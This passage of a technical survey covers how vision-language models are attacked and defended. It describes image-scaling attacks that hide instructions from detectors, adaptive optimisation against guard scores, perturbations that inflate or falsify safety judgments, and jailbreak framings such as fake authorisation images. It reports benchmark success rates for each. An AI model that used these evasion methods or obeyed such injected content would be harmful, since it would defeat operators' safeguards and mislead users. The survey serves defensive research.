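If the detector examines the original image but the model receives a resized copy, the two images may have quite different content. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described how an attacker can exploit this with an image that looks ordinary at full size but turns into a different image of the attacker's choice when software shrinks it. In an example from *Decamouflage* (2020), a person looking at the original sees a sheep, but the image classifier receives a picture of a wolf.

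The attacker wants an image A that satisfies two conditions:

A ≈ S and scale(A) ≈ T

Here S is the harmless picture, T is the picture meant for the model, and scale is the resizing operation. Both conditions can hold because common resizing methods use only a small number of the original pixels, as *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) explains. Suppose software shrinks a picture from 1,024 to 256 pixels on each side by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction. The one pixel in 16 that it keeps fully determines what the model receives, while a person viewing the original sees mostly the other 15.

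Resizing software that averages all the pixels in each small area removes this weakness, but an attacker can still hide words in broad patches of light and dark. Averaging preserves these patches and removes the fine detail that obscures them. İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, tested 300 images in which text drawn in sharp outlines lay over different text drawn in soft shading. At high resolution, people could read both texts, while most of the models read the outlined text almost as well as people did but almost never extracted all of the shaded text. At low resolution, the models read the shaded text but not the outlined text. A guard and a target model that receive the same file at different sizes could therefore produce different words even if both transcribe it competently.

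Zhao, Ji and colleagues measured how far an image must shrink before instructions hidden in it appear (*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, 2026). They made 300 textured pictures, each 512 by 512 pixels, and asked four closed models to describe each picture and any text in it. They counted an attack as successful if the description omitted the instruction at full size but included it after the picture was shrunk.

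| Pixels per side after shrinking | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| 64 | 58.8% |
| 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 | 5.6% |

*From Zhao and colleagues.*

The effect is strong only at sizes close to a thumbnail, whereas PaliGemma 2 already takes images at 224 pixels per side and many current models accept larger ones. The table also shows whether the models reported the text, not whether they obeyed it. When the researchers put the pictures on web pages, the two agents they tested took a relevant harmful action about 4% of the time, compared with baselines of about 2%. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports an 84.5% success rate for a resizing attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the two results would be comparable only if both studies shrank the images to the same degree and defined success the same way.

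The detector can also receive less detail than the model. Suppose a screenshot is 2,000 pixels wide and its letters are 12 pixels high. A detector that shrinks it to 500 pixels wide receives letters only 3 pixels high. *Hawkeye* reports that VLMs start to struggle with clean digital text at a height of about 5 pixels, so the detector would probably misread the letters. A model that cuts the screenshot into tiles without shrinking it would receive them at their original height.

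The most direct remedy is to run the detector on the exact resized image that the model receives. The company that runs the model can do this, but customers of a closed model often don't know how the provider resizes images. ScaleGuard, a detector from Zhao and colleagues, checks several possible sizes instead. It reads the image at 512 pixels and in nine smaller copies, one for each combination of three sizes and three resizing methods. It rejects the image if the smaller copies consistently contain text that is missing from the 512-pixel version.

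In a test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ScaleGuard reduced attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. On a slightly larger set, attack success was 68% without a defence and 67–69% with five ordinary treatments, including blurring and JPEG compression. In the VISTA study, smoothing weakened the computed noise, but it does little to words formed from broad areas of light and dark.

ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 clean pictures, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A detector that wrongly rejects 4% of clean pictures would still pass all 70 about 6% of the time. ScaleGuard also has to read every image ten times, and the researchers did not report how long that takes.

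## Attackers who design around the detector

Most of the attacks described so far were not built to get past the detectors that missed them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. For its designer, a detector that never changes is one more condition to meet:

minimise L(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and D(x′) < τ

The detector gives each input a suspicion score D and flags it if D reaches a threshold τ. An attacker who has the detector's weights can compute gradients for D as well as for the attack loss L, and so can use projected gradient descent to lower both. An attacker without the weights can still submit inputs, see which ones get through and revise the rest.

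Suppose 600 different altered pictures would fool a model, and a detector has a true positive rate of 98% on them. It still misses 12, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. A test with fixed attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on protection, because the worst attack does at least as much damage as the ones tested and may do far more. An adaptive test also gives only an upper bound, since a better attacker may exist, but that bound is usually closer to the truth. A fixed test still measures protection against people who copy published attacks without changing them.

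### Ten detectors for image classifiers

Researchers found this problem in image classifiers before VLMs became common. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. The detectors were designed to find computed changes in small pictures, mainly handwritten digits and 32-by-32 colour photographs of objects. Some used a second neural network, and others used statistical tests, blurring or randomisation.

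Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors with a stronger attack than some of the original tests had used. Six were much weaker than researchers had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. When the attacker had full access to each detector, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on the simplest pictures.

Two of the detectors had learned from examples of attacks. On handwritten digits, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new attacks by someone who didn't know about them. Carlini and Wagner then searched for pictures that would fool both the classifier and the detector, and succeeded every time. The average distance between the original and altered pictures rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 and 2.31 with one, an increase of only 10–13%. On the colour photographs, even when the attacker didn't know about the detectors,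 catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of harmless pictures.

Carlini and Wagner also found that the most obvious way to combine the attacker's two goals in one loss often made a detector look much stronger than it was. So when a detector survives an adaptive test, it may be robust, or the attack may have been poorly designed.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered picture and classifying it are closer in difficulty than they seem. Detection seems easier because the detector doesn't have to work out what the picture originally showed.

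In his proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered picture within ε of x, either rejects the picture or gives the right class. From any such detector, Tramèr builds an ordinary classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector accepts the picture, returns the detector's class.
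2. If the detector rejects x̂, it searches every picture within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that picture.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

1. If the detector accepts x̂, the class is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must still find something, because the original x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x.
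3. The search may find some other accepted picture, x′. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
4. Within ε of x, the detector accepts only pictures that it classifies correctly, so the class of x′ is right too.

With ε = 8/255, for example, an attacker could move a pixel's red value from 120 to 124. The search would then cover values from 120 to 128, all within 8 steps of the original.

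Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. If computing time didn't matter, the option to reject inputs would exactly double the size of the changes a system could withstand.

Computing time matters because nobody can run the search reliably. A 32-by-32 colour photograph contains 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to 9^3,072 pictures to check, or about 10^2,931. Gradient methods could look for an accepted picture without checking them all, but the guarantee would fail if they missed the only one, which they might.

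The theorem is still useful for judging claims about detectors. The classifier it describes needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence so far suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. A claim of robust detection at ε should therefore be as surprising as a claim of equally robust classification at ε/2.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. The results for 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best one known. Miller and colleagues' 2019 results, for instance, implied at least 75% robust accuracy on small photographs, while the best classifier reached only 30% at half the distance. Either such a detector was a major breakthrough in classification, which nobody had claimed for any of the 12, or its reported protection was wrong. The theorem doesn't show which is true, but other researchers later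 broke many of these detectors.

Most of the 14 had faced only fixed attacks. Raghuram and colleagues did use an adaptive attack in 2021, and their detector still missed at most 19% of attacks on small photographs, with 20% false alarms and 5% ordinary errors. Even if these errors never overlapped, the detector would be right on at least 100 − 19 − 20 − 5 = 56% of pictures. The best classifier was right on 10% at half the attack distance, so Tramèr suspects that the Raghuram team's attack was too weak. In the team's test on handwritten digits, the attacker was allowed to make changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit, and so could simply replace one digit with another.

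The theorem is most relevant to detectors such as MirrorCheck and CIDER, which look for small computed changes, although Tramèr's proof concerns fixed classes and VLMs answer in free text. It is much less relevant to readable text. The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the correct answer must stay the same for every image within the chosen distance. Tramèr notes that the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey the inequality. A pop-up can change pixels from black to white, and a limit on pixel changes that allows this also allows every other possible picture, including ones with a different correct answer. A disguised request may have no harmless original from which to measure the change.

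### Adaptive tests of multimodal detectors

Tests of multimodal detectors, including LoD and RCS, have often used only published attacks. The main tests in *JailDAM* (2025) use fixed collections of attacks. The "adaptive memory" in its full title is part of the detector and does not refer to an adaptive attacker.

MirrorCheck is an exception. Fares and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the target model, the image generators, the encoders and the detection method. The attacker had to make the model describe the altered image falsely, yet the picture generated from that description had to resemble it. These goals conflict, which should help the detector.

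Gradients can't pass through the words of the description, so the researchers used a trained approximation for that step. They report that MirrorCheck remained useful against the attack, but a better approximation might make the attack stronger, so independent researchers need to test the result.

The broadest test of web agents is AdaptiveVPI, Zhang and colleagues' benchmark of ordinary-looking website notices. The defences it tests include detectors that read screenshots, guards that check each action an agent proposes, and warnings added to the agent's instructions. The attacker knows how the defence works but not its weights, and can revise the notice for up to ten rounds using the defence's responses. An attack succeeds only if the agent downloads a file, types into a fake sign-in page or grants a permission before the defence raises an alarm.

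Attacks succeeded 91.87% of the time on average across 10 defence set-ups for agents that work from screenshots alone, and 91.99% across 11 set-ups for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. If each set-up counts equally, these averages imply that even the best defence let through at least about 19% of attacks in the first group and 12% in the second. These rates don't isolate the effect of the rewriting, since some notices may have worked unchanged. Detectors that read only screenshots were also at a disadvantage because they never received the harmful link.

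Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Faceted Attack* that their attack had an overall success rate of 58.5% against VLMs protected by several safeguards, and 52.8% against commercial models.

Adaptive testing has gone further in text, although *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises the field for still testing most language model defences only against old, fixed prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against twelve defences and more than 50% of the time against eight others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on the language model Qwen3-4B. The best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. Some of the defences that did best against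 fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones.

Some defences hold up in their developers' own adaptive tests. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a guardrail for text agents that kept low error rates against an automated search for new attack templates. The search used feedback on which attacks succeeded, but it was only one method.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a fuller test for defences that control an agent's actions. The attacker knows the defence's rules and tries several methods. The evaluators report how often attacks succeed, how much of its ordinary work the agent can still do, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much computation the defence adds. Most of this test would also suit image and audio detectors.

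### Attacks on the guard itself

A guard model that reads images is a VLM, so an attacker can compute pixel changes to mislead it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested this on general VLMs prompted to score images for safety from 0 to 100. They altered 750 unsafe images by at most 8/255 per pixel value. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the judge, the average safety score rose from 28 to 83 under a short scoring prompt and from 11 to 55 when the prompt included a detailed safety policy. Random noise raised the average by only five points under the short prompt and barely changed it under the detailed one.

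With the short prompt, LLaVA-1.5's safety rating rose only slightly, from 78 to 80, but only because the model already rated the unaltered unsafe images as fairly safe. All these figures are averages, so they don't show how many images would pass a particular threshold.

The reverse attack makes a guard block harmless pictures. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attacker who slightly alters ordinary photographs and posts them online. Other people download the photographs and use them in innocent requests, which the guard rejects. Because the attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, the attack moves each photograph's embedding towards those of many unsafe images, so that the guard classifies the picture itself as unsafe.

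The researchers altered 100 photographs from each of two collections and paired each with ten realistic requests, such as questions about the picture or instructions to edit it. They replaced any request that caused a false alarm when paired with the original photograph, so the alarm rates without an attack were close to zero.

| Guard | First collection, ε = 8/255 | First collection, ε = 16/255 | Second collection, ε = 8/255 | Second collection, ε = 16/255 |
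|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 82.8% | 80.5% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 85.9% | 78.4% | 83.2% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 77.2% |

*Harmless inputs that each guard flagged as unsafe after the attack, from Shi and colleagues. The collections are TextVQA and VQAv2.*

Attackers could also choose which category Llama Guard 3 Vision assigned to an input. About 80% of altered inputs received the intended category, either violent crime or sex-related crime. Ordinary image processing only partly protected the guard. JPEG compression reduced one attack success rate from 78% to 71%, and smoothing reduced it to 61%. The researchers say that people wouldn't notice the changes, but they support this with sample pictures and a computed similarity score rather than a test with people.

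Each false alarm means that a service rejects a customer and may have to handle a complaint or do a manual review. Shi and colleagues add that users may lose trust in the service or turn off its safety features, and that the service may take stronger action against people it wrongly suspects. They did not measure any of these effects.

The total harm depends on how widely the altered pictures spread. Suppose a service receives a million harmless images a day, of which 1,000 are altered, and the guard flags 80% of those. That adds 800 false alarms. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of unaltered images already produces about 10,000. The attack would do more damage if it affected a picture that many people use, or if it targeted a single business whose product photographs have to pass the guard.

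### Making adaptation more expensive

Defenders can argue that real attackers rarely have the access that researchers assume. An operator can keep the detector secret, limit queries, make the detector's decisions partly random or retrain it often. Some evidence supports each measure, but none has reliably stopped an adaptive attacker.

The evidence for secrecy is strongest when the attack depends on computed pixels. Shi and colleagues made images to trigger false alarms in one guard, and these worked on the other guards only 0.7–3.7% of the time. They attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders. Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL to compute images meant to inflate picture-quality scores, but GPT-5's scores rose by less than one point out of 100.

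Keeping a detector secret protects it much less if it is built from a public model. Wang and colleagues tested two specialised safety evaluators, trained from LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. Images computed on general models from the same families raised the evaluators' average scores from 27 to 61 and from 35 to 62, respectively. Carlini and Wagner also evaded detectors whose weights they didn't have, by training a substitute in the same way on different data. Attacks made of ordinary words may not need the weights, as AdaptiveVPI shows, though its attacker knew how each defence worked.

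Limiting queries makes it harder for attackers to learn from failed attempts, but the limit may have to be very low. AdaptiveVPI's attacker had only ten rounds per page. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker got Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 to reveal all the secrets in their instructions within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed them too. That test examined the models' own safeguards in text, so it provides little evidence about the right limit for an image detector.

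An operator could also give the attacker less to learn from by returning the same short refusal each time. In AdaptiveVPI, the feedback could include the defence's explanation or full response, which a real service need not reveal. But attackers can also prepare on a different agent. Zhang and colleagues report that pages refined against one agent also worked on others without further queries.

Randomness stops an attacker from preparing for one exact detector. For example, if MirrorCheck's random version drew one of four generators and three of ten encoders, it would have 4 × 120 = 480 possible combinations, even before adding noise to the encoders. Fares and colleagues argue that this randomness makes a fully informed attack computationally intractable.

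That claim is probably too strong. An attacker doesn't need to predict the draw if a picture works on most draws, and can optimise for the average, as designers of physical patches do for different camera angles. A picture that fails once against a random detector may also pass on a later try. If it has an independent 20% chance of passing each time, it has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. Randomness therefore works better with a limit on repeated submissions. Tramèr adds that randomised defences are notoriously hard to evaluate, so a failed attack on one is weak evidence of robustness.

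Retraining helps against attacks that the operator has already found, as the quick improvement in RCS showed. But the trained detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study caught nearly all familiar attacks, then failed completely once the attacker took them into account. In the prompt-injection study on Qwen3-4B, training on generated attacks was similarly brittle when the examples left out some of the attacker's strategies. An operator who retrains often may still shorten the time that each new attack works.

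## How much of the attack success current detectors cover

Tests with published attacks let researchers compare many defences on the same inputs, but they can't replace adaptive tests. Two large benchmarks allow such comparisons. Omni-UBench counts the inputs that guard models flag, while OmniSafeBench-MM counts the attacks that still succeed with a defence in place.

### What guards flag in Omni-UBench

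Wang and colleagues tested 15 models on Omni-UBench, their collection of labelled samples. They asked seven general models for a safety verdict, and the other eight were dedicated guard models. More than half of the samples are jailbreaks, in 22 variants.

The benchmark also has two controls made of harmless inputs. The first pairs a picture, recording or video with a sentence typical of jailbreaks, such as a request to list the steps of the activity shown. The second replaces the original content with a white picture, silence, a blank video or a repeated filler word.

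| | Text | Images | Sound | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on plain harmful requests (out of 100) | 81 | 58 | 86 | 85 |
| Jailbreaks caught | 75% | 64% | 76% | 76% |
| Ordinary harmless inputs flagged | 10% | 17% | 12% | 15% |
| Harmless inputs with jailbreak-like wording flagged | Not tested | 46% | 29% | 39% |
| Blanked inputs flagged | 17% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

*Averages over the models, calculated from Wang and colleagues. Two of the 15 models do not accept video. The first row combines the share of requests caught with F1, a score that also takes false alarms into account.*

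The guards did worst on images in every row. Part of the reason is SIUO, a dataset of harmless texts and pictures that are harmful only in combination, of which the guards caught 39% on average. They also caught only 43% of MML attacks, which encode the request, and 41% of CipherChat attacks, which encode it in text with Morse code and other ciphers. Almost no guard scored near the CipherChat average, since six caught at most 2% of the attacks and three caught at least 99%.

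A blank picture contains nothing harmful, so a guard that calls it unsafe must be reacting to something else. The researchers replaced one kind of input at a time, so the original question apparently stayed beside the blank picture. The guard may be responding to that question or to the format, or it may simply tend to answer "unsafe". In each case, its catch rate on the original attacks overstates how well it understands pictures. The next table compares six of the models on inputs that combine text and images:

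| Model | FigStep caught | MML caught | Ordinary harmless flagged | Jailbreak-like wording flagged | Blank pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (general) | 93% | 1% | 93% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 99% | 93% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 (general) | 90% | 95% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| MultiGuard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 95% | 67% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
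| OmniGuard-7B | 77% | 9% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

*From Wang and colleagues.*

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B caught 93% of FigStep attacks but flagged the same share of ordinary questions about harmless pictures, so its verdicts did not separate the two. MultiGuard caught every FigStep and MML attack and passed nearly all the ordinary questions, but it also flagged most blank pictures and most harmless pictures with jailbreak-like wording. It probably recognises the sentences that these attacks place beside their images. An attacker who rewrote the sentence might get past it, while an innocent user who wrote something similar would be refused. Wang and colleagues built this version of MultiGuard on another model, so the original may behave differently.

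Passing blank pictures doesn't prove that a guard can interpret images either. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B passed them all but flagged 74% of harmless pictures with suspicious wording. OmniGuard-7B made few mistakes on any of the harmless inputs but missed 91% of MML attacks. MiMo-V2.5 had the best overall balance, but it is a general model with 311 billion parameters, and few operators would want to run one that large just to check each input.

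Extra training had erratic effects. The researchers trained three guards on about 9,400 samples that did not include MML. The share of MML attacks caught rose from 0% to 94% for MiniCPM-o-4.5, from 21% to 63% for Qwen3-Omni-30B and from 0% to 21% for Phi-4-Multimodal. But MiniCPM-o-4.5 also called 96% of silent recordings unsafe after training, up from 0% before.

The fairly good average for video depends on which videos the researchers used. GuardReasoner-Omni-7B scored an F1 of 0.97 on the SafeWatch videos, so it caught at least 94% of the harmful ones. In Omni-SafetyBench, it caught 8% of the harmful videos that had no accompanying text or sound. All the models averaged 42% on such videos and 93% when text and sound came with the video. The models may have relied mainly on the words and sound, although the study did not test this directly.

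### Which defences reduce which attacks

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, tested 13 defences on GPT-4o by running the same four attacks with and without each one. Their definition of success is fairly strict, because a judge must score the answer at least 3 for each of harmfulness (from 1 to 10), how well it fulfils the request (from 1 to 5) and detail (from 1 to 5).

HIMRD, the only one of the four attacks not yet mentioned, divides the harmful meaning between the image and the text. Among the defences, AdaShield-S adds protective instructions to the prompt, QGuard classifies the input, and MLLM-Protector checks the model's answer and rewrites it if it is harmful.

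| Defence | CSDJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 12.9% |
| AdaShield-S | 9.1% | 1.3% | 37.9% | 1.4% |
| JailGuard | 3.1% | 9.1% | 56.1% | 10.1% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 9.2% | 55.5% | 10.1% |
| ECSO | 13.2% | 8.3% | 27.5% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 21.6% | 9.4% | 55.7% | 1.3% |
| QGuard | 18.7% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, checking answers | 18.4% | 8.5% | 19.9% | 7.6% |
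| MLLM-Protector, checking answers | 14.9% | 4.6% | 0.3% | 3.7% |

*ASR on GPT-4o with eight of the 13 defences, from Jia and colleagues.*

The attacks and the model stay the same, so these figures show how much of the attack success each defence removed. QGuard removed more than 99% of it for MML but only 19% for CSDJ. JailGuard removed 86% for CSDJ but less than 1% for MML. When all 13 defences are compared by the attack each handled worst, MLLM-Protector did best, but it removed only 35% of the successes of its worst attack, CSDJ.

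JailGuard and QGuard have opposite strengths, so an operator could run both and refuse anything that either one flagged. Each of the four attacks should then succeed no more than about 3% of the time. But the operator would also get both detectors' false alarms, and JailGuard alone raised many in the RCS researchers' test.

Jia and colleagues write that some defences make the model less helpful, but their tables don't show how any of them treat harmless inputs. The scores for detail and for fulfilling the request cover only answers to harmful requests. QGuard's result on MML may be near-perfect because it decodes the request or because it rejects anything in MML's format. MultiGuard's results in Omni-UBench show why that difference matters.

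The paper's text also makes one defence look stronger than its results table does. The text describes ShieldLM, which checks answers, as having a consistently low ASR of about 8–21%, but in the table MML succeeded 56.3% of the time with ShieldLM in place, almost exactly as often as with no defence.

### What separating the parts of an attack shows

Most jailbreak collections change several things at once, for example by rewording the request, adding a picture and moving the text into it, so their success rates don't show which change helped. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied each part separately. It combined 272 harmful goals with six ways of wording the request, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction (as text or inside the image), and tested the resulting 16,320 inputs on each of 16 models.

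The wording of the request had the largest effect on attack success. Averaged over the models, requests presented as a story succeeded 64% of the time, while requests that gave the model a system role succeeded 23% of the time. Success varied far more within individual models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave harmful answers to 91% of requests framed as academic analysis and to fewer than 1% of those with a system role, so a benchmark that used only one framing could make it look very unsafe or very safe.

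Pictures had a smaller effect, and it came from what they showed:

| Picture beside the request | ASR |
|---|---|
| Authorisation document | 47.7% |
| Identity credential | 45.2% |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% |
| Blank picture | 37.0% |
| Random noise | 35.5% |
| No picture | 34.8% |

*Average over the models, for six of the nine conditions in MMJailBench.*

A document that appears to authorise the request raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points, while a blank picture raised it by two. Neither a tampering detector nor a harm classifier that examines only the picture is likely to flag such a document, because it is a problem only when combined with the request.

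Attacks that put the instruction inside the image succeeded 40.6% of the time on average, compared with 50.7% for typed instructions. Models misread some of the images, but leaving those cases out raised the rate only to 42.3%. The lower rate for images seems to conflict with the idea that models refuse typed requests most reliably. This may be because the typed versions were already wrapped in effective jailbreak wording, which left less for the image to add. The gap between the two rates was about 34 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash but under one point for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

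The overall attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers. MMJailBench reports very close agreement between GPT-5 and human experts, which makes a large bias less likely. The study did not test any guards, so it shows which parts of an attack a detector would need to consider but not whether current detectors consider them.

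### When attacks are rare

In Omni-UBench, 78% of the samples are harmful. Most services probably receive a much smaller share of attacks, which greatly increases the proportion of alarms that are false. If T is the true positive rate, F the false positive rate and π the share of inputs that are attacks, then

precision = T·π / (T·π + F·(1 − π))

Suppose a detector catches 94.1% of attacks and flags 10.1% of harmless inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless inputs. The second column shows what would happen if the operator could reduce the false positive rate to 1% and still catch as many attacks:

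| | 10.1% of harmless inputs flagged | 1% of harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 941 | 941 |
| False alarms | 100,899 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 8.6% |

Even in the second case, more than nine in ten alarms are false. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 0.09% of harmless inputs.

The figures in the second column are also optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer attacks. A version of the LoD paper, *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), reports that most of the older detectors it tested caught very few attacks, and often none, at a 1% false positive rate. At MirrorCheck's 8% catch rate on VAJM attacks, the operator in the example would get 80 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Precision would be 0.8%, slightly worse than at the looser setting, and the detector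 would miss 920 attacks.

Studies of text detectors have also found that precision falls sharply as attacks become rarer. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test of prompt-injection detectors, one detector's precision was 89% when one in ten inputs was an injection, 43% when one in 100 was, and 7% when one in 1,000 was.

A detector's precision also depends on the kind of harmless input it receives. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUROC of 0.88. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 11.7% if the harmless cases were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult. An operator therefore can't predict the number of false alarms from the attack rate alone.

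An operator also cannot rely on a threshold chosen with curated test data. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several text detectors so that they would flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then tested them on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, the detector from the study of pseudo-malicious prompts, flagged 23.6% of these prompts with Llama 2 as the target and between 11.6% and 27.2% across four models. At the Llama 2 rate, an operator who planned for about 50,000 false alarms in a million inputs, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, could receive about 236,000.

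Tehabsim and colleagues found that using real users' prompts to set the detectors' thresholds controlled false alarms better. But the detectors then missed many attacks of some kinds, even where the AUROC was high. Changing a detector's reference examples could also improve its results on one kind of attack and worsen them on another.

The harm from low precision depends on what the service does after an alarm. If it refuses every flagged input, the detector in the first column blocks about 101,000 harmless requests to stop 941 attacks. If an alarm only triggers a slower, more careful check, that check has to handle about a tenth of the traffic, which may be manageable.

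### Why success rates and detection rates do not subtract

If an attack succeeds 57% of the time and a guard catches 43% of such attacks, it is tempting to conclude that 14% still succeed. But that calculation assumes that every attack the guard caught would have worked. If a is the attack success rate without a guard, the rate with a guard that blocks flagged inputs is

remaining ASR = a · (1 − s)

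where s is the share of the *successful* attacks that the guard flags. Detection studies usually report d, the share of *all* attacks flagged, including those the model would have refused anyway. If a reader knows only a and d, the remaining ASR could be anywhere from the larger of 0 and a − d to the smaller of a and 1 − d. Subtraction gives the lowest value that these figures allow.

MML had a 57% success rate on GPT-4o in OmniSafeBench-MM, and detectors caught an average of 43% of MML attacks in Omni-UBench. If both studies had used the same inputs, between 14% and 57% of the attacks could still succeed despite detection. The studies used different inputs, so even that range is unreliable. With defences in place, Jia and colleagues measured success rates from 0.1% to 56.3%.

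FigStep shows the opposite problem, where a small change in ASR reveals little about detection. Its success rate against GPT-4o was 9.7% without a guard and 9.4% with Llama Guard 4. The guard may have missed nearly all the attacks, or it may have caught many that GPT-4o would have refused anyway. Counting the guard's refusals separately from the model's, as Zhang and colleagues did, would settle this.

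Detection rates from different papers can't be compared directly either. The new detector in *VLMShield* (2026) reportedly missed none of the FigStep attacks, whereas the models in Omni-UBench missed 22% on average. VLMShield may be better, but these figures can't show that because its developers chose their own threshold and test data. Attack success rates also depend on the judge and on what counts as success, as the VisInject results showed.

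The field lacks a large matched test on current multimodal models. For each attack, researchers would record whether it works without a detector, whether the detector flags the input, and whether a check on the model's answer catches what the detector missed. They would set every detector to the same false positive rate, using harmless inputs like those a real service receives. They would also report results for each attack separately, because an overall average could hide a complete failure on one attack, as the MML results show.

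Some studies come close to measuring how much of the attack success detectors cover. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) starts with text jailbreaks known to work and counts how many get past its input check, then how many of those its output check catches. It also reports a false positive rate of 1.6% on harmless text. *JailDAM* tests attack detection and the prevention of harmful answers on the same collections of multimodal attacks. The guard tests by Zhang and colleagues cover both attack success and false alarms, but on a small scale. PHANTOM's fixed set of attacks on recent models would be a good starting point for a larger test.

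For prompt injection, the companies that build agents are best placed to run such a test because they can switch off their own safeguards. They would need to publish the success rates of the same attacks with and without those safeguards.

A reported attack success rate would also need to come with an explanation of how attempts were counted. Anthropic's figure of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser would be impressive if it meant that attackers who had 100 tries at each scenario succeeded in only one scenario in 100. It would be much less reassuring if one try in 100 succeeded, because an attacker could keep trying.

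## Defences that do not depend on recognising the attack

No defence that Jia and colleagues compared in OmniSafeBench-MM worked well against all four attacks. Operators can rely less on detection if they treat every input as a possible attack. They can train the vision encoder to resist altered pixels, clean each image before the model receives it, combine several answers, or limit what a successful attack can make the model do.

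### Vision encoders trained on altered images

Computed pixel changes work by moving an image's embedding, so developers can train an encoder whose embeddings move less. At each training step, they use projected gradient descent to find a damaging change within a budget, then adjust the encoder's weights to reduce the damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, call their version DAFT. Part of its loss is

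L = ‖F(x′) − F₀(x)‖²

where x is the clean picture, x′ the altered one, F the encoder in training and F₀ a frozen copy of the original encoder. Because the new embeddings stay close to the old ones, developers can put the new encoder into a finished VLM without retraining the rest. DAFT also pulls the altered picture's embedding towards that of its caption and away from the most similar caption of another picture.

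One version of LLaVA-1.5 used a CLIP encoder trained against changes of up to 4/255. Another used an encoder trained against the same size of change with FARE, an earlier method that compares only the picture embeddings.

| Encoder | General questions, no attack | General, ε = 2/255 | General, ε = 4/255 | Questions about text in the picture, no attack | Text, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
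| Original CLIP | 76.7% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 45.3% | 0.8% |
| FARE | 67.6% | 40.2% | 33.0% | 26.4% | 12.6% |
| DAFT | 66.7% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 25.2% | 12.6% |

*Accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2 and TextVQA, from Wang and colleagues.*

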